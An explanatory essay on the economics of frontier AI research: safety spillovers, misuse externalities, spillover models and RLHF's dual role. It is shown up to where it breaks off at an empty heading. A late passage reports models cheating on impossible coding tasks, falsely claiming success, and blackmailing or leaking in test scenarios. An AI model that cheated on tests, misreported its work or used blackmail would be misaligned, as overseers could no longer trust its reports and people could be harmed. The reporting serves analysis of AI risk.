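# Safety Spillovers and Misuse Externalities of Frontier AI Research

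## What are safety spillovers and misuse externalities?

Safety spillovers and misuse externalities are two effects that research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has on people who had no part in it. A safety spillover is the benefit that others get, without paying, from a developer's safety techniques, meaning methods, tools or findings that make harm from an AI model less likely or less severe. A misuse externality is harm from deliberate abuse of AI that falls on people other than the developer whose research made the abuse possible. Both effects are largest when the research comes from frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Economists have studied similar effects in other industries for decades, mostly in separate literatures. Those who study innovation usually recommend more research than firms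 would choose, while those who study pollution usually recommend less of the polluting activity.

Suppose a frontier developer finds a way to train a model to be far better at spotting flaws in software. This is capability research, which makes models able to do more. The developer sells the model to companies that want to repair their code. Some of the income is new, and some comes from customers who leave a rival. The second part is a contest gain, because rivals lose exactly what the developer wins. To sell the model safely, the developer also builds a filter that recognises requests for help with a break-in, and publishes how the filter works. Rivals can then copy it with little effort beyond reading about it. A criminal gang gets past the filter and uses the model to attack a hospital network in another country. The hospital never bought anything from the developer, and its patients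 can't vote in the country that makes the developer's laws. Harm in a country other than the one where the research took place is called transboundary harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the project costs 60 million dollars and brings in 100 million, 40 million of it at rivals' expense. The filter saves rivals 15 million, and the attack costs the hospital 30 million. Leaving aside what customers gain, the developer makes a profit of 40 million, but the combined result for the developer, its rivals and the hospital is a loss of 15 million. If the filter had saved rivals 50 million, the combined result would be a gain of 20 million, and the developer's profit would still be 40 million.

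The filter's value to rivals and the hospital's loss are both externalities, which are effects of a decision on people outside it that the decision-maker has no financial reason to consider. The social optimum is the level of investment that maximises total benefit minus total harm and cost for everyone affected. Developers left to themselves instead reach a non-cooperative equilibrium, in which each does what is best for itself given what the others do, even if all of them would gain by changing course together.

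### Knowledge that leaks to others

In 1984, the economist Michael Spence proposed a simple model of research leakage in which a constant share of each firm's spending on research and development (R&D) flows to its rivals free of charge. Amir, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Spillovers, subsidies, and second-best socially optimal R&D* that a share of 0 makes research a purely private good and a share of 1 makes it a purely public one. Much of the later literature adopted this assumption, including *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), whose model is small enough to work through.

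Two firms sell the same product at a price of $a - bQ$, where $Q$ is their total output. Firm $i$ does $x_i$ units of research at a cost of $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Its cost of making one unit of output is $A - x_i - \beta x_j$. Each unit of its own research lowers that cost by 1, and each unit of its rival's research lowers it by $\beta$, the fraction that leaks. The firms choose how much research to do, then how much to produce.

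Working back from the output stage, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that a firm's output rises with its own research in proportion to $2-\beta$. More leakage weakens this effect, because the research also makes the competitor cheaper. The rival's research changes the firm's output in proportion to $2\beta-1$. With $\beta$ below one half this is negative, and the rival's research does the firm more harm through lost customers than good through lower costs. Above one half, the leaked knowledge is worth more than the lost customers. If each firm decides alone, each does

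$$x^{*}=\frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5\,b\gamma-(2-\beta)(1+\beta)},$$

whereas the research that maximises the welfare of firms and consumers together is

$$x^{**}=\frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{2b\gamma-(1+\beta)^2}.$$

The table shows the model's results for $a=20$, $A=10$, $b=1$ and $\gamma=4$. It adds two intermediate cases: firms that choose research jointly but still compete for customers, and a planner who sets research while the firms still compete on output.

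| Share that leaks ($\beta$) | Each firm decides alone | Firms choose research jointly | Planner sets research only | Planner sets research and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.22 | 2.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 3.13 | 3.78 |

As leakage grows, firms do less research even though research becomes more valuable to everyone. Cooperation increases research only when $\beta$ is above one half. Below that, two firms that decide together do less research than they would separately, because much of what each would gain is the other's loss.

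The last column overstates the effect of leakage alone, because the planner in that column also removes the firms' market power. Amir and colleagues' comparison isolates that effect better, because their planner cannot remove market power. They find that firms do as much research as the planner would choose when nothing leaks, and fall further short as leakage rises. They also cite a result by the economist Kotaro Suzumura in which the planner would choose less research than rival firms do, so even in this literature firms do not always underinvest.

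How much knowledge leaks depends on the kind of research. In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) argued that generic results, obtained before firms start to compete over products, are harder to keep private than specific development work. A published method for testing whether an AI model will help with an attack looks much more like the generic kind. If so, their economic model implies that developers will underinvest badly in dedicated safety research, which aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm.

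Leakage is hard to measure because a firm's research helps and hurts other firms at the same time. In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects by placing US firms on two maps. Firms are close on the technology map if they patent in the same fields, and close on the product map if they sell in the same industries. When a firm spends more on research, firms close to it only on the technology map should gain knowledge, and firms close to it only on the product map should lose customers. To check that research caused these effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. Knowledge spillovers clearly outweighed the harm to competitors, and the gross social return to R&D was at least twice the private return.

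Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, using a larger sample of 1,985 firms and financial data running to 2015. They put the social return on an extra dollar of R&D at 58 per cent and the private return at 14 per cent, though they call the welfare calculation rough. Other methods also put the social return above the private one, but by a different amount. Adhami, an economist at Stanford University, uses the ages at which US firms close to infer that spillovers create a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 44 in Lucking and colleagues' estimates. Public R&D seems to have high returns too. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a pound of public R&D outside defence brings a gross social return of between 140 and 210 per cent.

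These figures don't transfer directly to frontier AI because they are averages over many industries. Lucking and colleagues say that if rivalry outweighed knowledge spillovers, firms could do too much research, in what they call an "arms race". Frontier developers sit close together on both maps, with similar methods and similar products, so the average does not settle which effect is larger for them. The regressions also measure effects only on firms' market value, patents, productivity and R&D, so they would not capture an attack on a foreign hospital or an attack prevented by a borrowed filter.

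### Harm that falls on outsiders

The economics of pollution starts from the opposite case, in which an activity profits the firm and harms its neighbours. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes can injure pedestrians who, unlike the driver, did not choose the car. Those injuries reduce the maker's profit only if something forces the maker to pay for them.

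Customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that award damages, and regulators can all give companies an incentive to make their products safe. Askell and colleagues note that with perfect information and well-functioning markets, companies would spend the right amount on product safety on their own. They doubt that this describes AI, where few buyers can judge how risky a system is. For example, a company may sincerely prefer to build a facial recognition system that nobody can use against political dissidents, but if it faces neither liability nor regulation, the safeguards may cost it more than they save it.

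They assume that companies care only about profit, though they say they do not believe this. Employees and founders also care about consequences, so the assumption gives a worst case. The argument also depends on speed being valuable. Where late entrants do better than pioneers, for instance by copying them, a company loses less by taking its time over safety.

This literature therefore describes two errors that can occur together: doing too much of a harmful activity and spending too little on making it less harmful. A factory, for example, can run for too many hours and also install too few filters. The standard remedy for harm is a tax equal to the damage, and for knowledge spillovers it is a subsidy equal to the benefit (economists call both Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou). To set either one, a government must be able to measure the damage or benefit. *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies*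 (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2016) shows that a subsidy could correct research spillovers perfectly if the government knew how productive each firm's research was. Firms know this but governments mostly do not, so the best feasible policy falls short of a perfect correction.

The externality is harder to correct when some of the damage falls abroad. Suppose misuse of a model does damage of 100, with 30 falling in the developer's own country. A government that counts only harm to its own residents will set the tax at 30, so neither it nor the developer takes the other 70 into account. The countries that suffer that damage can prosecute attackers they catch and protect their hospitals against attacks, but they cannot tax or license a laboratory abroad. Correcting the full externality requires an agreement between governments, or a home government that chooses to count harm to foreigners.

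### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Who bears a harm depends on how it comes about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

- **Misuse** is harm that a person intends and an AI model helps with, such as fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon.
- **An accident** is harm that nobody intended, from a model that fails at its task: a wrong diagnosis, say, or faulty code in a payment system.
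- **Loss of control** means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, beside ordinary failures of reliability.

Systemic risks, such as damage to labour markets, have no single culprit or fault behind them. They are close to what Askell and colleagues call structural risks, a term borrowed from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing all harm into accident and misuse hides how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. The objection is fair, and the categories can also overlap. The attack on the hospital, for example, was both misuse by the gang and a failure of the developer's filter.

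Even so, the distinction matters for the economics. Accidents often hurt the customer first, and customers who notice will pay less or leave. With misuse, the customer may be the attacker, who has no reason to leave, and the victim is someone else who has no business to withdraw. A serious loss of control could hurt everybody, including the developer, so even a selfish developer would consider its own share of the damage, though not the share that falls on others.

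Safety techniques that reduce accidents do not automatically reduce misuse. Training a model to follow its user's instructions more faithfully should reduce accidents, but it does nothing to stop a user whose instructions are criminal. Many formal models of competition between AI developers describe only loss of control, usually as a single disaster that harms all players. Applying their conclusions to misuse requires further argument, because misuse may harm only people who are not players.

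### AI safety as a global public good

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out of it. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are global examples. Participants in several international dialogues on AI have proposed adding AI safety to the list. The fullest treatment of this idea is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, a group of sixteen from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They present the idea as a framework to examine, and say that not every author agrees with every point.

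On their account, the claim covers the knowledge, measures and practices that keep AI systems safe, which should be open to all and benefit all, whoever contributed and wherever they live. This differs from the broader idea that AI itself is a global public good, which is already hard to defend given export controls. Blomquist and colleagues derive a free-rider problem from the two properties. A company that pays for safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and each company or state can hope to rely on the efforts of others. Markets will then supply too little safety, and governments acting individually may do the same.

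Blomquist and colleagues take a partial solution from the economist Mancur Olson. A "privileged" actor gains so much from a public good that it will fund the good alone. A great power with much to lose from AI-assisted attacks might fund safety research for its own protection, and other countries would benefit. They add that great powers acting separately may provoke each other into a race.

The label "public good" fits some parts of AI safety better than others. A published technique is a public good in the strict sense. A technique that a developer keeps secret is what economists call a club good, because it would serve others just as well but the developer can exclude them. A low worldwide risk of AI-assisted attacks is a public good, but no single developer can supply it, because it depends on what the least careful developer of a sufficiently capable model does.

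Safety work and capability work overlap, so sharing everything is not an obvious answer. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make models more capable, and that some work only on highly capable models. A state that shares measures that increase capability with a rival may also be giving it military capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, is a well-known example of a technique that served both safety and capability.

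## When do developers invest too much, and when too little?

Whether developers do too much research depends on whether safety spillovers or misuse externalities are larger, and on how much of the developers' income comes at rivals' expense. The small economic model below combines all three effects, using invented numbers for illustration. Its parts are standard. The cost of research rises with the square of the amount of research, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and spillovers are proportional to research, as in Spence's. The most similar published model is in *Technology Diffusion, Abatement Cost, and Transboundary Pollution* (Heal and Tarui, 2008), where countries choose how much to pollute and how much to invest in cleaner technology, and both the pollution and the technology cross borders.

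### A model with one choice

There are $n$ countries, with one frontier developer in each. Developer $i$ chooses an amount of capability research $x_i$ and pays $cx_i^2/2$ for it. A unit of research has four effects:

- It is worth $a$ to the developer, after subtracting any harm in the developer's own country.
- It brings each other country a safety benefit $s$, because developers there pick up some of the safety techniques.
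- It does misuse harm $h$ in each other country.
- It wins the developer a contest gain $r$. The rivals lose the same amount in total, or $r/(n-1)$ each.

Adding these up gives the net benefit to country $i$:

$$(a+r)\,x_i-\frac{c\,x_i^2}{2}+\sum_{j\neq i}\left(s-h-\frac{r}{n-1}\right)x_j .$$

The sum at the end is the effect of foreign research on country $i$. Developer $i$ has no control over it and so ignores it. One more unit of its own research brings in $a+r$ and costs $cx_i$, and the developer stops when the two are equal. In the non-cooperative equilibrium, each developer therefore chooses

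$$x^{N}=\frac{a+r}{c}.$$

A planner who cares about all countries equally counts different things. One more unit is worth $a$ in the developer's country and $s-h$ in each of the others. The contest gain drops out, because rivals lose what the developer wins. The social optimum is

$$x^{*}=\frac{a+(n-1)(s-h)}{c},$$

and the difference between the two is

$$x^{N}-x^{*}=\frac{r-(n-1)(s-h)}{c}.$$

Developers do too much research when this expression is positive and too little when it is negative. The private value $a$ does not appear in it, so the profitability of research does not affect whether developers do too much or too little. The cost parameter $c$ affects only the size of the error. If costs rise steeply, perhaps because chips are scarce, developers stay close to the optimum.

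The table covers three cases with $n=3$, $c=1$ and $a=10$. The last column shows how much net benefit the three countries together lose because developers choose separately.

| Safety benefit $s$ | Misuse harm $h$ | Contest gain $r$ | Developers choose | Social optimum | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 1.5 |

When developers don't compete for each other's business, they invest too little if $s$ is larger than $h$ and too much if $h$ is larger. They choose 10 in both cases because they ignore both the safety benefit and the misuse harm, while the optimum is 12 in the first case and 8 in the second. In the bottom row, the safety benefit still exceeds the misuse harm, but developers do too much research because each does it partly to take business from the others.

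The contest does some good here, though. The top and bottom rows differ only in $r$, and the joint loss is smaller with the contest. Rivalry moves developers from 10 to 13, which overshoots the optimum of 12 but is closer to it. With $r=2$ they would reach it exactly. A contest between developers is wasteful only to the extent that it more than offsets the safety benefits they ignore, so evidence of fierce competition does not by itself show that there is too much research.

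The joint loss equals $nc/2$ times the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. A planner who is slightly unsure of $s$ and $h$ can therefore leave small gaps alone with little loss.

### How much adoption is enough

The safety benefit $s$ combines two questions that call for different evidence: how useful a developer's safety techniques could be to others, and how far others use them. Let $\hat{s}$ be the benefit to each other country if its developer made full use of the techniques, and let the adoption rate $p$ be the share of that benefit the developer actually realises. Then $s=p\hat{s}$, and substituting this into the gap shows that developers overinvest when

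$$p<\frac{h+r/(n-1)}{\hat{s}}.$$

The numerator is the total harm a unit of research does to each of the other countries, including both misuse harm and that country's share of the contest losses. Foreign research leaves a country better off only if the safety benefit its developer adopts is greater than this harm.

With $\hat{s}=5$ and $h=2$, the threshold is 0.4 when there is no contest. With three developers and $r=3$, each rival loses 1.5 and the threshold rises to 0.7. If the true adoption rate is 0.5, the optimum is 11. Developers choose 10 without a contest, which is too little, and 13 with one, which is too much.

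If $r$ reaches 6, the threshold reaches 1. Above that, developers overinvest even if everyone adopts everything. More developers dilute the contest term. With eleven developers and the same $r$ of 3, each rival loses 0.3 and the threshold falls to 0.46. This assumes that a larger field does not raise the stakes, which it might.

In this example, each additional unit of misuse harm $h$ raises the threshold by 0.2, so someone who knew the adoption rate precisely but was unsure whether $h$ was 2 or 3 might still not know whether developers invest too much or too little.

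### Adding dedicated safety research

So far, safety techniques have been a by-product of capability research. Developers can also do safety research for its own sake. Let $y_i$ be the amount, at a cost of $ky_i^2/2$. Each unit is worth $b$ to the developer, for instance because its products fail less often, and $g$ to each other country. The developer chooses $b/k$, while the optimum is

$$\frac{b+(n-1)g}{k}.$$

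Developers therefore do too little safety research whenever it has any value to others. The amount of capability research affects the size of this shortfall, as the next example shows, but never turns it into an excess. So developers can invest too little in safety research while investing too much in capability research.

The third case ($s=3$, $r=3$) shows how they interact if misuse harm now depends on safety effort. Each unit of safety research lowers the harm that each unit of the developer's capability research does in every other country, so $h=3.5-0.5y$. With $b=6$ and $k=6$, a developer on its own does 1 unit of safety research, which leaves $h$ at 3, and 13 units of capability research. The optimum is 3 units of safety research, which brings $h$ down to 2, and 12 units of capability research.

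Developers here make an error of level, doing one unit too much capability research, and an error of composition, doing 13 units of capability research for every unit of safety research when the best ratio is 4 to 1. Each developer spends 87.5 on research in total, against 99 at the optimum. A government that looked only at total spending would conclude that there was too little AI research, even though there is too much capability research. A general subsidy would increase that excess, and a general tax would push total spending further below the optimum.

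The next table compares the possible corrections.

| What the planner controls | Capability research | Safety research | Harm $h$ | Net benefit per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 1 | 3 | 48.5 |
| Capability research only | 10 | 1 | 3 | 53 |
| Safety research only | 13 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 62.6 |
| Both | 12 | 3 | 2 | 63 |

The best amount of capability research is 12 units if the planner can also correct safety effort, but only 10 if it cannot. When safety research stays at 1 unit, each unit of capability research does harm of 3 abroad. This cancels the whole safety benefit, so the planner has no reason to go beyond the 10 units that are worthwhile at home. Without the correction to safety effort, 12 units would give each country a net benefit of 51, compared with 53 from 10 units. An argument for a high level of frontier research that assumes good safeguards therefore does not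 justify that level without them.

Petrakis and Poyago-Theotoky (1999), in *Technology Policy in an Oligopoly with Spillovers and Pollution*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary industry. They added pollution to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, so that when research lowers costs, the resulting growth in output does environmental damage. The government can subsidise or tax the research, but a different authority sets the tax on emissions. When that tax is zero, firms do nothing to clean up, and the best policy is a subsidy for research only if

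$$d<\frac{3\beta}{1+\beta},$$

where $d$ measures how steeply pollution damage rises and $\beta$ is again the share that leaks. Otherwise the government should tax research. With $d=1$, leakage has to exceed one half before a subsidy makes sense, a condition with the same shape as the adoption threshold. With no leakage, any damage at all justifies a tax. A higher emissions tax raises the best subsidy. As an example of an uncorrected industry, Petrakis and Poyago-Theotoky cite Greek oil refining, which had expanded output thanks largely to innovation policy, with no clear environmental policy to regulate it.

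In the table, correcting safety alone captures nearly all the available gain, but this depends on how well safety research works. If each unit of safety research lowers harm by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, and harm is still 3 when developers decide alone, correcting safety effort adds 0.6 to the net benefit per country, while correcting capability research still adds 4.5. The composition of research is therefore the main concern if safety research can greatly reduce misuse, but the level of research becomes a bigger concern if safety research achieves little.

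### Can developers ever do enough safety research?

A developer might also win customers from its rivals by being safer. This contest gain would push its investment in safety research towards the optimum. In the example, a unit of safety research at the optimum saves each of the two other countries 6, so the developer would invest the optimal amount only if the contest gain were 12 per unit, twice what safety research is otherwise worth to it.

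How strongly customers reward safety may depend on a company's place in the supply chain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single language model provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then make their own safety investments and compete for customers. An accident harms the firm whose chatbot caused it, through lost reputation or penalties. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't give it the full surplus that its safety work creates.

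Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, so this is some evidence that they invest too little in safety. The setting is fairly favourable to safety, since the harm in Tsoy's model falls on a paying customer. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and a hospital attacked by a stranger would have no part in the bargaining.

Start-up costs make the shortfall worse. In the illustration, a developer can do a little safety research at little cost, but a new line of research may require a team and computing time before it yields anything. The developer on its own makes a surplus of 3 from safety research, so if starting a programme costs 4, it does none, even though at 12 units of capability research the programme would be worth 27 to all countries together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about AI, saying that exploratory safety research is probably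 undersupplied because it has large spillovers and fixed, upfront costs. The paper makes a stronger claim about exploratory work than about incremental refinements of existing methods, and it infers the undersupply from the features of the research rather than measuring it.

Heal and Tarui found an exception. In their model, countries invest in technology for reducing pollution, which plays the role of safety research here. If the technology makes each further cut in pollution cheaper, countries acting alone always invest too little in it, however much of it spills over to other countries. But some technologies lower the total cost of a cut while making each further cut more expensive. Renewable and nuclear power cost a great deal to build and almost nothing extra per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Carbon capture costs about 20 dollars per ton by Heal and Tarui's rough figures (5 for capture,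 10 for transport and 5 for storage).

Countries acting alone cut pollution less than they would if they decided together. A technology with low fixed costs and high running costs suits a country that plans to cut only a little, so these countries can value it more than a planner would and invest too much in it. This happens when $(N-1)\lambda$ is small, where $N$ is the number of countries and $\lambda$ is the share of technology that leaks. When $(N-1)\lambda$ is large, the value of the leaked knowledge outweighs this effect and countries invest too little.

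Safety work on AI could have the same problem. Having staff review suspicious requests is cheap to set up, but the cost rises with every request they check. A safeguard trained into an AI model may cost far more to develop but little to apply to another million requests. Developers who want only modest protection might put too much effort into improving methods like staff review and too little into improving safeguards like the trained one. The claim that developers do too little safety research is therefore stronger for research that makes strong protection cheaper than for safety research in general.

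### What happens when the assumptions change

The value $a$ already subtracts harm in the developer's own country, which assumes that courts, regulators or customers make the developer pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If each unit of research causes 2 units of domestic harm that the developer never pays for, developers in the first case choose 12 instead of 10. This matches the optimum only because ignoring domestic harm offsets their original underinvestment.

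**Benefits other than safety.** Foreign customers and researchers may gain more from frontier AI than they pay for it, and such gains raise the optimum as $s$ does. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic growth model that simulates the effects of AI automation, has an optional setting for these gains. In this setting, a planner representing society undervalues the wider benefits of AI research and so invests too little. The setting includes only positive externalities, which guarantees this result. In the notation above, it corresponds to setting both $h$ and $r$ to zero.

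In the illustration, no developer changes its plans when another does more research, because every effect is a constant amount per unit. In Heal and Tarui's model, countries do react to each other. A country that can borrow technology has less need to develop its own, so investment falls as leakage rises, while the optimal level of investment can rise or fall. Lucking and colleagues found signs that US firms do the opposite and research more when others do, with somewhat stronger evidence than earlier work. If frontier developers behave like those firms, a contest would push research further than $r$ alone implies.

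In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose progress lowers each other's profits. They find that a high enough risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits can sustain restraint. The linear illustration cannot produce this restraint.

**Harm that rises faster than capability.** An AI model that can carry out a whole attack may do far more than twice the damage of one that can carry out half. To allow for this, let the harm in each other country be $hx+qx^2/2$, so that one more unit of research does harm of $h+qx$. The optimum becomes

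$$x^{*}=\frac{a+(n-1)(s-h)}{c+(n-1)q}.$$

In the first case, developers chose 10 units of research and the optimum was 12. A $q$ of only 0.1 lowers the optimum to 10, and a $q$ of 0.25 lowers it to 8, so developers go from doing too little research to doing too much. The adoption threshold also rises. With $\hat{s}=5$, no contest and 10 units of research, setting $q=0.1$ raises it from 0.4 to 0.6.

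Whether further investment is worthwhile depends on the balance of benefit and harm from the next unit of research, which can differ from the average. Further research may not be worth doing even if earlier research was well worth it. Evidence about the misuse of earlier, weaker AI models could therefore understate the harm from further research today.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows how this can play out inside a single firm that uses AI. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, $\alpha$, and how much to spend on security, $d$. Its profit is

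$$(\theta+\mu)\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta-d,$$

where $\theta$ is the capability of the AI, $\mu$ is how ready the organisation is to use it, and $\lambda$ is how costly a breach is. Wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more damaging. Greater capability also makes a breach more damaging, because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access to data and more authority to act before their controls can contain them.

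When $\lambda\theta$ is above 1, the firm's best deployment is $\theta+\mu+1-2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}$. With $\lambda=4$ and $\mu=4$, it is 2 at a capability of $\theta=1$, falls to 1 at 4, returns to 2 at 9 and reaches 5 at 16. Between capabilities of 1 and 4, better AI leads a sensible firm to use less of it, even after the firm adjusts its security spending. In the social calculation, losses that fall on outsiders act like a higher $\lambda$ and widen the range over which the best deployment falls. This fall disappears if the firm can limit what the AI can reach. Choi presents the link between capability and access as a condition that holds in some firms, and does not claim to have measured it. The model covers deployment, not development, but the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding how much more capable to make a system that it cannot yet contain.

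Environmental economists often drop the assumption that countries are identical. Donnini and Sacco (2024), in *Social equity in international environmental agreements*, for example, start from asymmetric countries whose emissions benefit each of them privately and harm them all. Similarly, developers in the illustration can differ, so that each has its own optimum. Suppose there is no contest and all three developers choose 10. The first publishes useful safety techniques and guards its AI models well, with $s=4$ and $h=1$, so its optimum is 16. The second publishes little and guards its AI models badly, with $s=1$ and $h=4$, so its optimum is 4. The third has $s=h$ and an optimum of 10. Their combined 30 units is the best total, but the first should do more and the second much less. This is another error of composition, between developers instead of between kinds of research, and it would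 not show up in any industry-wide figure.

In the optimum, a unit of benefit in one country also offsets a unit of harm in another. If countries are unequal, some may lose at the optimum unless others compensate them, so countries could agree on the best total and still disagree about who should bear the harm.

**Countries without a developer.** Most countries have no frontier developer. They can suffer misuse, but they benefit from a safety technique only if the companies that supply them use it. Suppose we add ten such countries to the first case, and each unit of research brings each of them a safety benefit of 0.2 and misuse harm of 0.5. Each country's net loss is only 0.3 per unit, but together the ten countries subtract 3 from the value of every unit. The optimum falls from 12 to 9, so developers who choose 10 now do too much research.

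If their net harm stays at 3 whatever the adoption rate among developers, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7, as it did with a contest gain of 3. Better safeguards in the products these countries buy would lower the threshold again. An agreement among the three countries with developers would leave out this harm, so they would settle on 12 units and think they had solved the problem.

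## Does capability research produce safety knowledge?

The safety benefit in the model exists only if capability research yields something that makes AI safer, which other developers may then use or ignore. Capability research could do this in three ways. The same method may make an AI system both safer and more capable. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in strong systems, so researchers need them to study it. Strong systems may also be able to do safety research themselves.

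### One method for both purposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of a method that serves both capability and safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This works well for a game with a score, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that a simple formula often produces behaviour that earns the reward without giving people what they wanted. They linked this to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values.

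Their method learns the reward from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour people pick, and the system trains to earn as much predicted reward as possible. People then compare clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle continues. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

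$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Two clips with equal predicted reward totals each have a 50 per cent predicted chance of being preferred, and a clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the predictor to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made. For a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips.

Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. On some tasks, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward. These were advances in capability as well as safety, since a method that gets a system to do what people want with little human effort also makes it easier to get the system to do more.

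Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF advanced safety or capabilities more. Paul Christiano defended the work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF mattered little commercially at that point and that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also expected safety research to cause only a small part of capability progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up AI. A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion invested in capability research. The response was that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how much language models had already improved.

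Comparing two OpenAI models provides a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, to maximize a learned reward. Commenters disagreed about how much better the successor was, and the two models may have had different training data.

The two sides disagreed less once they estimated the size of the effect. By the critic's estimate, ten billion dollars was 2 to 5 per cent of total AI investment in 2023, and one commenter guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. The same commenter put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money might count three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go to the most advanced systems. These are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole,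 and RLHF was one part of it, so they are weak evidence about the effect of RLHF alone.

Even if the critic is right, RLHF is weak evidence for a safety spillover from capability research, because in this case safety research raised capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "capability externality". Capability research did contribute, though, because the 2017 experiments relied on reinforcement learning algorithms that other researchers had developed to make systems perform better.

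In the model, safety research could only help other countries, but its capability side effect can also harm them. If each unit of safety research brings $e$ units of capability, its value to each other country changes from $g$ to $g+e(s-h)$. If $g$ is 6, $e$ is 0.5, and the misuse harm from capability, $h$, exceeds its safety benefit, $s$, by 1, the value falls to 5.5. With the same $g$, $h$ and $s$, the side effect would cancel the benefit only if each unit of safety research brought six units of capability.

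### Dangers that appear only in strong models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has long argued that safety research needs frontier models. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said that the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it did not want the most safety-conscious researchers to work only on systems far behind the frontier.

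Some evidence suggests that stronger models create new problems to study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of its attempts. Such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, and people give the hardest tasks to the strongest models.

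More capable models also tended to do worse in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared 21 models' scores on two knowledge tests with how often each model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. The rank correlation was −0.44, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory. Still, someone who had studied only the weaker models would probably have underestimated the problem.

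Critics mostly dispute what follows from this. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that safety work would go better once more advanced AI was available, because reckless people would have it too and its output would be harder to trust. Another objected to safety research in which researchers deliberately build models that show dangerous behaviour, such as turning on their overseers. To fail in the way a more dangerous future system would, a model may need some of the same abilities, and building those is capability research.

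The argument also conflates having access to a strong model with being the first to build one. Safety researchers need access, which a developer could give to outsiders without training anything new. The argument can also be circular. If a developer discovers that its new model would blackmail people, the discovery is useful to others only if they are going to build similar models. If nobody else would have built one for years, much of the new knowledge is about a danger the developer created.

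### Models that do safety research

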